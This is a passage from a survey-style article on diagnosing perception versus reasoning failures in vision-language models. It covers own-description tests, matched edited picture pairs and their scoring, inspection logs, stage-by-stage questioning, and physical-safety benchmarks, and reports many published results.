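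Such mistakes also affect the training. When the model's final answer is wrong, the method reduces the penalty on its observations if the reasoner succeeded and increases it if the reasoner also failed. Wang, Xu and colleagues say the reduction makes the method robust to a reasoner that fails on good observations, but the reduction applies only when the reasoner succeeds. A model that described the broken noodle correctly and then answered wrongly would get the larger penalty if the reasoner also failed.

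The method still seems to help on average. Accuracy on V*, a test of fine visual detail, was 86.6% with the perception reward and 79.7% without it. But an evaluator explaining a single wrong answer can't average out the errors.

In the 44 cases in the other corner, the observations were insufficient but the reasoner still got the right answer, perhaps by guessing. *CapRL* (2025), which trains models to write captions, reports that a text-only model can score well from captions that don't match the picture closely if the questions give too much away. In *DISSECT*, GPT-5 correctly answered 24.3% of the chemistry questions and 51.2% of the biology questions with no picture or description. With a text-only reasoner as capable as GPT-5, empty descriptions could therefore pass as sufficient for about half the biology questions. Screening out the questions that the reasoner can answer without a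 description helps here too.

### Facts that resist words

An own-description test works only if the model can write down what it has seen. *Position*, cited in the first section for its argument that spatial detail gets lost before reasoning starts, gives the main reason to doubt this. It predicts that object categories and rough layout survive the conversion from vision to language, but that geometric relations, connections between regions and fine strokes don't. If a model can use such a detail in the picture but can't express it, its description will be inadequate and the test will wrongly classify the failure as one of perception.

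*Position* supports its argument with the Turing Eye Test, 490 pictures that people can read but that are hard to specify in text. The four kinds of picture are words hidden in a larger scene, distorted 3D characters, colour-blindness plates and fused Chinese characters. Fifteen models from 2025 or earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored almost zero, even with 32 attempts per picture. Retraining only the vision encoder of a small Qwen model raised its first-attempt accuracy to between 87% and 94% on three of the four kinds, while retraining only its language model left accuracy below 1%. The improvement didn't carry over to pictures in other styles.

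These results are good evidence that the models couldn't see the patterns, but they don't show that the patterns are hard to describe. The answer to each picture is a word or a few characters, which anyone who sees it can write down. If an own-description test led us to attribute the failures here to perception, we would be right.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection better support. It examines cases in which a model's internal representations still contain the necessary visual detail. The model reasons using the name of the thing in the picture if it has a familiar one, and otherwise produces unreliable descriptions that include invented details. *VisRes Bench* (2025) similarly finds that models reason well from text descriptions but poorly from pictures, and attributes the gap to the step of putting visual content into words. *VRIQ* leaves rotation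 and 3D puzzles out of its check of descriptions because text can't express them well.

Wang, Xu and colleagues reply that an explicit argument needs definite premises, such as "the slope is positive", which can be stated in words. They accept that a maze is hard to put into words. *Position* also limits its claim to tasks that need fine spatial detail and accepts that reasoning in text suits many others.

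### Rigidity, reach and fit

Many physical tasks depend on facts that ordinary words such as "broken", "hollow" and "wet" can describe, and a model that sees the noodle in two halves can easily say it is broken. The reply works less well for some attributes than for others.

A description usually conveys whether an object is rigid, because a reader can mostly infer this from the material. Someone who learns that one tool is steel and another is foam knows which will bend. Degrees of stiffness are harder to convey. A plastic ruler is stiff enough to push a ball out from under a sofa but not to lever the lid off a paint tin, so the description also needs to include the ruler's thickness.

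Reach depends on lengths, which a model can estimate in its description. Suppose the skimmer and tongs together are 2 metres long and the model's estimate is within 10%, or 20 centimetres. That is accurate enough if the debris is 1.5 metres away, but not if it is 1.9 metres away. A model that doesn't know the question may not mention length at all. An instruction in the style of *Prism* to estimate every object's length would fix that without revealing which object to choose.

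Fit is the hardest of the three because it is a relation between two objects. A description written without the question might mention the round handle of the skimmer and the scalloped jaws of the tongs, but not whether one fits inside the other. Listing every relation isn't practical, because seven objects form 21 pairs and each object has several parts. If the model is given the question, it can write that the handle fits between the jaws, but then it has already solved the main difficulty of the task while describing the picture.

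Measurements can help with simple shapes, such as a 3-centimetre handle and a 4-centimetre gap. They help much less with a key and a lock, or a chip of china and the mug it came from, because the match depends on an outline that is hard to put into words. A model could judge these correctly from the picture and still write a useless description. For such tasks, evaluators should keep the picture and ask directly whether the two parts fit.

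## Changing one attribute in the picture

When a fact is hard to put into words, an evaluator can change it in the picture instead of describing it. In a matched pair of pictures, the task, its wording and the rest of the scene stay the same while one attribute changes, and the right answer changes with it. If a model gives the same answer to both pictures, its answer didn't depend on that attribute.

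### A whole noodle and a broken one

The pool problem needs a small repair before it can form a pair. The tongs would lengthen the skimmer enough whether or not the noodle is broken, so "the tongs" would be a right answer to both pictures. An extra sentence fixes this:

> Debris is lying at the bottom of a deep pool, and the skimmer can't reach it. Which object would you use to lengthen the skimmer: the tongs, the goggles or the pool noodle? The tongs are for the barbecue, so use them only if nothing else works.

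The right answer is now the noodle when the noodle is whole and the tongs when the noodle is broken. Both pictures come with the same text, so a model can't get both answers right from a hint in the text.

The old answer may still be correct after an edit. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, give the example of a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If an editor removes the headlights, "a car" is still right. For multiple-choice questions, *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) avoids this problem by editing a single object or attribute to make a chosen wrong option true and the old answer false.

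### Scoring the two answers together

A pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A model that always picks the noodle gets half the pictures right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets both right in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs when there are two options, and in ¼ × ¼ = 6.25% when there are four. These figures assume the model receives one picture at a time. If it receives both together and always guesses two different answers, the chance scores rise to 50% and about 8%.

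Counting every option can also underestimate how often a model would succeed by guessing. The pool question has three options, so a model that picks at random would get both pictures right 1 time in 9. But hardly any model would choose the goggles, and one that guesses between the noodle and the tongs would get both right 1 time in 4.

Many studies publish only a score for each kind of picture. Let *R* be the share of right answers on the original pictures, *F* the share on the edited ones, and *P* the share of pairs with both right. Then

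*R* + *F* − 1 ≤ *P* ≤ the smaller of *R* and *F*

The lower limit holds because the share of pairs with both answers wrong, 1 − *R* − *F* + *P*, can't be negative. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026), which asks whether pictures are real or fake, reports this share and the other three outcomes separately. One detector in that test called both pictures real in 89.4% of pairs. Its accuracy per picture was therefore between 45% and 55%, close to what guessing would give, but it got at most 10.6% of pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing.

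The same scoring works for video. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model scored 40.2% on Minimal Video Pairs, a test of physical understanding, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for random guessing.

### When the answer stays the same

Leaving out the goggles, the pool pair has four possible results:

| Answer for the whole noodle | Answer for the broken noodle | Likely explanation |
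| --- | --- | --- |
| Noodle | Tongs | It detected the break and used it |
| Noodle | Noodle | It missed the break, or detected it and didn't use it |
| Tongs | Tongs | It rejects foam noodles whatever their condition, or ignores the sentence about the barbecue |
| Tongs | Noodle | It is guessing, or has the effect of the break backwards |

An attribute question can distinguish between the two explanations in the second row. The evaluator shows each picture again and asks whether the noodle is in one piece or several. If the model answers "one piece" both times, the problem is probably perception. If it answers correctly both times, it can see the break but didn't use it when choosing a tool. The evaluator has to ask about both pictures because a model might take the question itself as a sign that something is broken and answer "several" every time.

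A correct answer is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The question directs the model's attention to the break, so the model may not have read it until asked.

Correct answers to both pictures also need checking. If the picture of the broken noodle is always edited and the picture of the whole one never is, a model could learn to switch its answer whenever a picture looks edited. The evaluator can add a third picture by editing the whole noodle to have a blue stripe around its middle, where the break would be. The answer should still be the noodle. A model that guesses between two plausible options gets all three pictures right 12.5% of the time.

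*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) uses random edits and visible but irrelevant edits as controls. Edits to the evidence that a model had cited affected its predictions more than either control did. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) uses controlled changes to test models that judge whether an agent in a simple grid world has completed its task. The verdict should change when the goal is moved so that the same actions fail, but not when the same events are shown in an equivalent format.

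### Hiding or replacing the object

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, made cruder changes to pictures from existing benchmarks. They tested seven open models, mainly on POPE, which asks whether a picture contains a given object, such as a baseball glove. Starting from questions whose answer was yes, they blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The wording of the question stayed the same. Here is how often six of the models still answered yes:

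| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The two blackout columns are weak evidence that the models ignore what is in the picture. A black glove-shaped area on a baseball player's hand is a good reason to think there is a glove, and a black rectangle could be covering one. Qwen3-VL-8B's yes rate fell from 84% with the rectangle to 34% when a different object was visible in the same place, so many of its yes answers with the rectangle were probably guesses about what was hidden. The last column is more worrying, because the right answer there is no unless the scene had a second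 glove that the editor left alone.

Lan and colleagues also degraded whole pictures by mixing them with random noise. At the higher of two noise levels, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 96% to 60% on POPE, but only from 90% to 73% on A-OKVQA, which also requires general knowledge. With no picture, it scored about 50% on both. The model does use the pictures, but a rough impression of them seems to be enough for many A-OKVQA questions.

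An answer can stay the same while the model's confidence in it falls. Lan and colleagues measured this with the margin log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no). The model answers yes both at a margin of 4, where yes is about 55 times as likely as no, and at a margin of 1, where it is under three times as likely. The margins fell after every change to the object, so the models had detected some difference even when their answers didn't change. Evaluators with access to these probabilities should record them for both members of a pair.

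### Answering from habit

*Vision Language Models are Biased*, presented at ICLR 2026, tests Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a puma with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. All five models identified the subjects and counted correctly every time on unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the unaltered pictures, such as four legs for the puma.

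One of the seven tasks shows models optical illusions, both in their original form and altered so that the right answer is reversed. The models averaged 50.87% over the two versions, about what guessing would give. They scored only 23.74% on the altered illusions, which implies about 78% on the originals. So they usually gave the textbook answer, and they can't have got both versions right in more than about 24% of the pairs.

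Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%. For a logo on a shoe, the background includes the shoe, so removing it takes away clues to the brand as well as scenery. The share of habitual answers fell by 40.58 points, almost twice the gain in accuracy. About half of the habitual answers that disappeared were therefore replaced by other wrong answers, which suggests that habit wasn't the models' only difficulty. Some of the tasks are also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

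GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but still large drop for GPT-5, from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. Its prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, which probably strengthens the habit. Crops and enlarged views of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but they had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

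*CounterCount*, by Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), tests newer models and keeps most of the counts small, so counting should be easy. It has 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

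Alzahrani and colleagues tried several remedies, but none came near closing the accuracy gap between the models and people. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been altered. Four models that could reason at length before answering gained 3.8 points on average from doing so.

A five-legged puma is much stranger than a broken pool noodle, so these scores may understate how well models would do on ordinary tool-use tasks. Accuracy also varied by subject in *CounterCount*, where models got 82% of altered houses and similar structures right but only 20% of altered insects and other bugs. However, strangeness can't be the whole explanation. *Vision Language Models are Biased* also includes made-up grids in which one cell breaks the pattern, and models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of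 the time, although they had no real-world fact to rely on.

### Missing parts

Removing parts seems to cause models more trouble than adding them. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of pictures with parts added.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, studied removal in real photographs, with examples closer to tool use. From 175 photographs they made 452 edited pictures, each missing one part that the object needs in order to work, such as the spout of a kettle or the handlebar of a bicycle. They then asked whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. This is an attribute question with no task attached. In October 2026 they put it to nine models, five of which are shown here. The last column applies the limits on *P* given earlier:

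| Model | Right with the part present | Right with the part removed | Possible share of pairs right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 67–70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 53–54% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 44–50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 47% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 36–40% |
| People | 100% | 97.6% | 98% |

The figures for people are probably a little high, because the same people's answers were used to choose which pictures to edit again, but that effect is far too small to explain the gap. All nine models missed the same 73 removed parts.

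Luo and colleagues also told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part. When this report came after a wrong answer, the models kept that answer in 44–85% of cases. The detector was right in these cases, although it isn't unreasonable for a model to favor its own reading over a detector's. Adding a sentence to the prompt may therefore not be enough to correct a misreading.

### Where the attribute gets lost

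A model's vision encoder may have captured an attribute even when the model answers a question about it incorrectly. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, a simple classifier recovered the number of legs from the encoders' output with 95.26% accuracy, although the models almost always miscounted.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common this is for questions about colour, material and shape. For a red traffic light, for example, they checked at each layer of the language model whether the visual tokens covering the light pointed more strongly to the word "red" than to other colours. They then used a small classifier to decide from these comparisons whether the evidence was present. The classifier found the evidence in 84.4% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% of those made by Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

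The classifier can be wrong too, so Veikherman and colleagues also ran it on versions of the pictures in which the evidence was harder to see. If it still detects evidence in those, some of its other positive results are probably false. After adjusting for this, the estimates fell to at least 77.5% and 61.0%. Both models are small and fairly old, so the exact shares may not hold for current models.

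If perception ends with the encoder, most of these errors are not failures of perception. A better encoder would probably prevent few of them, because the evidence is already inside the model.

### Physical rules or traces of rendering

A model trained on matched pictures can also learn the wrong lesson from them. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) rendered 500 scenes, each in one correct version and ten that break a physical rule. For example, a shadow falls in the wrong direction or an object floats above its support. The model has to classify each picture as consistent or identify the rule it breaks.

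Because ten of every eleven pictures break a rule, always answering "inconsistent" gives 90.9% accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 88.4% before any training on these pictures, but it recognised only 2% of the correct scenes. If a model earned credit only for getting both a correct scene and one of its altered versions right, always answering "inconsistent" would score zero.

Esfahani and colleagues then trained the model on some of the scenes and tested it on others in three ways. The scores below are for naming the broken rule, averaged over the categories so that each counts equally (macro-F1):

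| Test | What differs from training | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | New scenes of the same kind | 64.0% |
| Appearance shift | New shapes, materials and lighting | 52.4% |
| Intervention shift | A new way of producing the same violation | 40.8% |

A wrong shadow, for example, can be made by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from a second rendering. The model was trained on one method, and the intervention-shift test used the other. If the model had learned how shadows should fall, it should have done about equally well with both. The drop of 23.2 points suggests that it had partly learned to recognize traces left by the method it was trained on, such as a faint halo where a shadow used to be.

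Some of the drop might come from violations that were harder to see, although Esfahani and colleagues matched the size of the affected area and the strength of the change. People scored 82.0% on the standard test, so the categories are not always clear-cut either. Models trained on the edited pictures are most at risk of relying on traces left by the renderer. A model that has never been exposed to this renderer's pictures can't have learned those particular traces, but it may still detect a smudge and treat it as a sign that something is missing.

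### Keeping an edit to one attribute

Image editors often change more than the evaluator asked for. An edit that breaks the noodle may also alter its texture, the light on the tiles or the shape of the goggles beside it. The edited pictures in *MissingBench-Verified* had been checked, but people still rated them 2.8 out of 5 for visible artefacts, compared with 1.4 for the originals.

These traces also undermine one of the study's experiments. A classifier inside Qwen3-VL-8B could distinguish edited from original pictures better than the model's answers did, which might mean that the model had detected the missing part. But when Luo and colleagues looked at individual regions of the pictures, the classifier did about as well on a region far from the missing part as on the region where it had been, so it may have detected the editing rather than the missing part. The result for animal legs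 could have the same weakness if that classifier was comparing original animals with edited ones.

One remedy is to put both pictures through the same software. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has the image model redraw the unaltered pictures as well, so they carry the same general traces. This doesn't remove traces at the edited spot, so the blue stripe on the noodle is still useful.

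Recent benchmarks check their edits in different ways. Luo and colleagues had three people answer the question for every picture, in shuffled order and without knowing which had been edited. They sent an edit back if at least two people still saw the part or gave the picture a high artefact score. Alzahrani and colleagues inspected every pair by hand and regenerated those that failed. *MinCU* (2026), which asks models to find small differences between two pictures, starts from about 13,800 edits and combines automatic scoring with human checks. *ReactBench* (2026) labels each edited picture by what is visible in it, even when this differs from the editing instruction.

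Ding and colleagues automated the check. Their software marks the target region, then accepts an edit only if it changed more than 10% of the pixels inside the region and fewer than 30% of those outside. Edits that fail get one more attempt, and about a fifth of them then pass. These limits suit large edits better than small ones. A hairline crack might change less than 10% of a tool handle and fail, while an edit that altered a quarter of the background would pass. For cracks, frayed rope and other small defects, the blind human check seems much safer.

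### Attributes that can't change alone

Some attributes, such as weight, can't be seen directly. To make a matched pair of pictures, one of an empty box and one of a full box, the evaluator has to add a sign of weight, such as bulging sides or a sagging shelf, and the model may respond to that sign without connecting it to weight. Stiffness poses the same problem, because a steel rod and a rubber rod look much alike on the floor, and the difference shows only when someone holds each by one end and the rubber one droops.

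People rely on such signs too, so it's legitimate for a model to use them. But a model that succeeds with one sign may not succeed with others. An evaluator can test this by using bulging sides in some pairs and a sagging shelf in others. The evaluator can also show the sign without the attribute. For example, if the steam over a pan comes from a kettle behind it, the pan may be safe to touch, and a model that refuses to touch it has reacted to the steam without accounting for its source.

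A pan can also be dangerously hot without looking hot. The evaluator then has to change the temperature in the text, from "cold" to "just off the stove". Such a pair can still show whether the model uses the temperature, but not whether the model can see it.

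## Locating the failure in physical tasks step by step

Changing one attribute shows whether a model's answer depends on it. But if the answer stays the same, the model could have gone wrong at any step between looking and answering. Evaluators can narrow this down by logging what the model inspects, questioning it at each stage, or labeling the errors in its written reasoning. For the pool problem, they could check whether the model opened a close-up of the noodle, ask it what rules out each tool before asking for a plan, or search its reasoning for a sentence such as "the noodle is long enough".

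### What models inspect before they answer

Qian and colleagues log inspections in MM-CreativityBench, where a model can view closer pictures before it answers. It starts with only the names of the objects. Inspecting an object provides a close-up and the names of its parts, and inspecting a part provides a close-up and a short written description. The instructions are to compare several candidates and not to accept the first plausible one. An answer is correct only if it names both the intended object and the intended part.

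Here are the results for five of the eight models, none of which had extra training for the benchmark. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right object | Right object and part | Had inspected the right part when the answer was wrong | Inspected the right part (all tasks) | Answered correctly after inspecting the right part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
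| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.7% | 24.0% | 11.1% | 32% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1% | 19.2% | 20.1% | 35% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 19.2% | 5.9% | 13% | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 42.6% | 15.6% | 6.8% | 20% | 72% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.4% | 16.5% | 1.8% | 11% | 86% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that grounding (tying the answer to the visual evidence) and reasoning limit these models more than exploration does. The logs don't support this very well. Across all eight models, only 1.8% to 20.1% of wrong answers came after the model had inspected the right part. In the rest, the model never opened the close-up of that part. When a model did open it, it usually chose the right part.

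The last column somewhat overstates how well the models do, because a model tends to inspect a part it already favours. Choosing what to inspect also depends on perception and reasoning. In the towel hook task, where the answer is the rubber pads on a shower curtain rod, Qwen3-VL-8B inspected the surface of a towel and answered on its third turn. It had dismissed the rod as rigid without inspecting it, so it never learned that the rod had pads. The log doesn't show why it didn't inspect the rod. It may have missed the pads in the scene picture, or it may have judged the whole rod by its metal tube.

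Qwen3-VL-32B fits the paper's conclusion better. In 75% of the tasks where it chose the wrong object, it had already inspected the right one, so it had a picture of that object and a list of its parts. GPT-5.4 had inspected the right object in only 22% of such cases.

Depending on the model, between 68% and 77% of the wrong answers named the wrong object altogether. For GPT-5.4 this was 188 of 269. Qian and colleagues nevertheless describe choosing the part, not the object, as the main bottleneck, citing the large gap between the first two columns of scores. When GPT-5.4 chose the right object, it also chose the right part 44% of the time, and an average object has between six and seven parts. Choosing the part is hard, but most of the failures happened before that, unless the models rejected the right object because they had overlooked its useful part.

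Scores fell when more of the other objects in the scene had similar uses, although models had done better with similar objects in the text-only *CreativityBench*. The number of turns hardly changed, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign that too little exploration wasn't the cause. It could equally suggest that too little exploration was the cause, because a harder comparison calls for more inspection and the models didn't do any more.

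A model can sometimes answer correctly without inspecting the right part. GPT-5.4 gave 37 of its 64 correct answers without opening the close-up of that part. The picture of the whole object, or just the name of the part, may have been enough.

Removing the pictures generally gave the lowest scores, though the size of the drop varied between models. Qian and colleagues show these scores in a bar chart without exact figures, and they don't say whether the models still received the written descriptions of the parts. If they did, the drop measures what the pictures add to those descriptions. For the Qwen models and InternVL3.5-38B, keeping only the latest close-up in the conversation often worked at least as well as keeping all of them, so losing access to earlier close-ups is probably not their main problem.

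### What training changed

The training experiments are better evidence that looking isn't enough. Qian and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to imitate worked solutions that inspect the promising objects and parts in an orderly way. They then trained them to prefer a well-supported response to a fluent but mistaken one. The 868 training tasks shared no scenes, objects or parts with the test. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

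| Stage of training | Right object and part | Inspected the right part | Answered correctly after inspecting it | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.6% | 29% | 51% | 18.9 |
| Imitation | 20.4% | 52% | 39% | 17.9 |
| Imitation, then preference | 41.7% | 37% | 96% | 6.2 |

After imitation training alone, the model inspected the right part in over half the tasks, but its score rose by less than five points. In 40.4% of its wrong answers, it had already opened the right close-up. The model now looked in the right places but had trouble choosing between the candidates. Preference training removed much of that trouble, and the model then needed fewer inspections. The larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved from 19.2% to 39.3% with both kinds of training.

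The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout, and the training pictures had at most 65,536 pixels, equivalent to 256 by 256. So the scores could more than double without a better encoder or very fine detail. Some of the gain might come from learning what kind of answer scores well on the benchmark, because the same procedure produced the training and test tasks, but this seems unlikely to explain all of it.

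One of the published solutions shows a failure that better vision couldn't have prevented, because the model had received the relevant facts in text. The task is to loosen hair and soap from the overflow slot of a sink, and the intended tool is the plastic comb of a beard trimmer. The untrained 4B model instead inspected a razor blade, which was described in the text as blocked and slightly hot. The model cited the blade's being partly visible and slightly hot as a sign that it was unobstructed and safe to use, and chose it.

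### Questions at each stage

An inspection log can't show what a model concluded from what it saw, so asking the model is a more direct way to find out. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) divides 35 simulated robot tasks into understanding, planning and execution, and scores each separately.

One of the tasks resembles the pool problem. A cube lies beyond the reach of a robot arm, and there is an L-shaped hook nearby. The robot has to drag the cube closer with the hook, put the hook down and then pick up the cube, because its gripper can't hold both. The model first answers questions about the objects, what the arm can reach and why the obvious action would fail. It then writes a plan as a sequence of sub-goals. People grade both. These are the average scores over all 35 tasks:

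| Model | Understanding | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 64.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.6% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 57.8% | 45.3% |

In the execution test, GPT-5.5 controlled the simulated arm by choosing one movement at a time. It succeeded in 11.3% of attempts on 16 of the tasks, although its plans for those tasks had scored about 70%.

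Maurya and colleagues give two different accounts of the gap between understanding and planning. In their main discussion, they describe models as much better at recognising constraints than at turning them into plans. In an appendix, they describe the gap as relatively small and suggest that models can usually plan once they understand the constraints. The appendix seems more accurate for GPT-5.5, since two of the 35 tasks account for nearly three-quarters of the model's gap.

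In one of those two tasks, a cube slides off a tilting ramp and the robot must have a bin in place to catch it. GPT-5.5 scored 80% for understanding and 0% for its plans. Such plans typically included the cube and the bin but had no step for tracking the tilt or predicting when the cube would slide. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well at both stages. In the hook task, all five models scored between 80% and 100% for understanding, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 40% for its plans, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 60%. A common mistake was to drag the cube closer and never put the hook down. These are fairly clearly failures of reasoning, because the plan broke a constraint already stated in the model's output.

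The published scores are averages for each task, so they don't show which plans followed from a correct understanding. In the task of pushing a ball through a gap, GPT-5.4-mini scored 75% for understanding and 90% for its plans. If these scores are shares of successful attempts, some plans must have worked without a correct understanding. But many of the scores are exactly 90% with no variation between runs, so they may be graders' marks, which would make the 15-point difference harder to interpret.

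The stages aren't independent. The planning stage receives the model's own list of constraints and must treat it as binding, so an early mistake carries over into the plan. Testing planning alone would require giving the model a correct list. The model also gets up to six more attempts if its plan scores badly on a quality check.

A question can also give the model some of the understanding it is supposed to measure. Two tasks ask the robot to balance a rod on a narrow ridge, 12 millimetres wide in one task and 8 in the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.3% for understanding on the wider ridge and 76.7% on the narrower one. Maurya and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt for the harder, narrower ridge, which encourages the model to think about the rod's centre of mass. In the pool problem, asking "What limits the reach of each tool?" could also reveal that reach is the difficulty.

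Some tasks depend on attributes that aren't visible in any picture. In one, three identical-looking cubes weigh 50, 100 and 200 grams, and the robot has to sort them by weight. All five models scored at least 90% for understanding, which here means recognising that the robot has to lift each cube to learn its weight. GPT-5.5's plans also scored 90%, but it never completed the task.

To test how many of GPT-5.5's execution failures came from misjudging where objects were, Maurya and colleagues gave it the objects' exact positions in text. Its overall success rate rose only from 11.3% to 18.8%, and its success rate on 13 of the 16 tasks stayed at zero. Misjudged positions therefore explain few of these failures. The small set of movements available to the model may explain some of the others.

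Most of the improvement came from a task in which every camera picture is upside down. With exact coordinates, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time, because it could ignore the pictures. Without them, it still lifted the cube in 30% of attempts, even though it scored zero for both understanding and planning. It sometimes did this by noticing that its movements had the opposite effect and correcting them, so a model can evidently act correctly on something it didn't mention when asked.

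### A rule in text and an attribute in a picture

Robots often have to apply a written rule to what their cameras show. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests this in part of ASIMOV-2.0, a safety benchmark from Google DeepMind. In one example, the text limits the model to lifting up to 10 kilograms with either arm and up to 20 with both. The model then has to judge the weights of objects in a picture from their appearance and point to those within the limits.

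This part of the benchmark has 164 pairs of a rule and a generated image. Human raters checked whether each image contained at least one object that violated the rule, and Jindal and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least 80% of them agreed. This helps guard against the missing attributes described earlier, since a forbidden object has to be recognisable to most people.

A model violates the rule if any of its points falls inside a box drawn around a forbidden object. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The tests used models available in September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, so the rates are a poor guide to what current models do. The measure also favours cautious models, because a model that points to fewer of the objects it might lift has fewer chances to violate the rule, and one that points to nothing has none.

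A violation alone isn't enough to tell which step failed. The model may have misjudged the weight, ignored the rule or aimed badly. In an example from Jindal and colleagues, the model's written reasoning suggests another cause. The rule forbids touching anything hot from friction, and the picture shows a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section. A Gemini Robotics model wrote that this section was extremely hot and that it had to avoid touching it, then pointed to it. The model had been asked for items that met the rule but misread this as a request for items that broke it. It would have received the same violation score if it had never noticed the smoke.

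Jindal and colleagues then trained the model on 200 further examples with a fixed form of reasoning, in which it listed the objects, labelled each one as allowed or forbidden, and pointed only to the allowed ones. After this and some reinforcement learning that penalised violations, the model had a lower violation rate than any of the other models, and its reasoning was about half as long. A fixed form like this would also help an evaluator. If a forbidden object is missing from the list, the model probably overlooked it. If the object is listed but mislabelled, the model misjudged either the attribute or what the rule meant, and a follow-up question about the attribute could show which.

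More time to think also reduced violations, especially for small models, although the GPT models didn't improve consistently between medium and high effort. This suggests that some violations came from careless reasoning, but a model that thinks for longer may also examine the picture more thoroughly.

### Danger in text and on video

Other parts of ASIMOV-2.0 test whether models can recognise danger in a short written scenario or a generated video of a few seconds. The model chooses the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower on the videos than on the text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a smaller drop. Jindal and colleagues call this a modality gap.

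The comparison isn't matched, however. The 319 text scenarios and 287 videos draw on the same database of injuries treated in US hospitals, but the study doesn't describe any pairing between them. Raters judged only 6 of the text scenarios to carry no risk of injury, whereas 193 of the videos show no realistic injury, including some potentially confusing cases. Jindal and colleagues also removed videos when raters disagreed too much about the last moment at which someone could have intervened, but they didn't apply this filter to the text scenarios.

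The text can also reveal the danger. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A reader hardly needs to think to choose "poisoning". In a video, the viewer would have to recognise a small white object as a pill and notice where it came from.

GPT-5's drop is large enough that some of it probably reflects trouble with video. To find out how much, someone could describe each finished video in writing, without naming the danger, and ask GPT-5 the same question about the description and the video.

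### Errors in the working

In many tasks a model answers only one question, and its written reasoning is the only intermediate step that can be inspected. In 2025, Kanade and Ganu asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain its answers to 150 IQ-style puzzles, mostly about patterns of simple shapes. They classified the errors in its explanations by hand as errors of perception, reasoning or arithmetic.

The model solved 41% of the puzzles. Of its 62 correct answers, 18 (29.0%) contained a perception error, and only 34 (54.8%) contained no error of any kind. With so few answers, the true rate of perception errors could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 41%. Kanade and Ganu also wrote a simpler question about each picture, such as how many triangles it contains. Several models sometimes solved the puzzle but got the simpler question wrong, so the evidence that models can answer correctly despite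 perception errors doesn't rest only on how people interpreted the model's written reasoning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, but newer models also reach correct answers after giving mistaken descriptions, as Claude Opus 5 did on the *VRIQ* puzzles.

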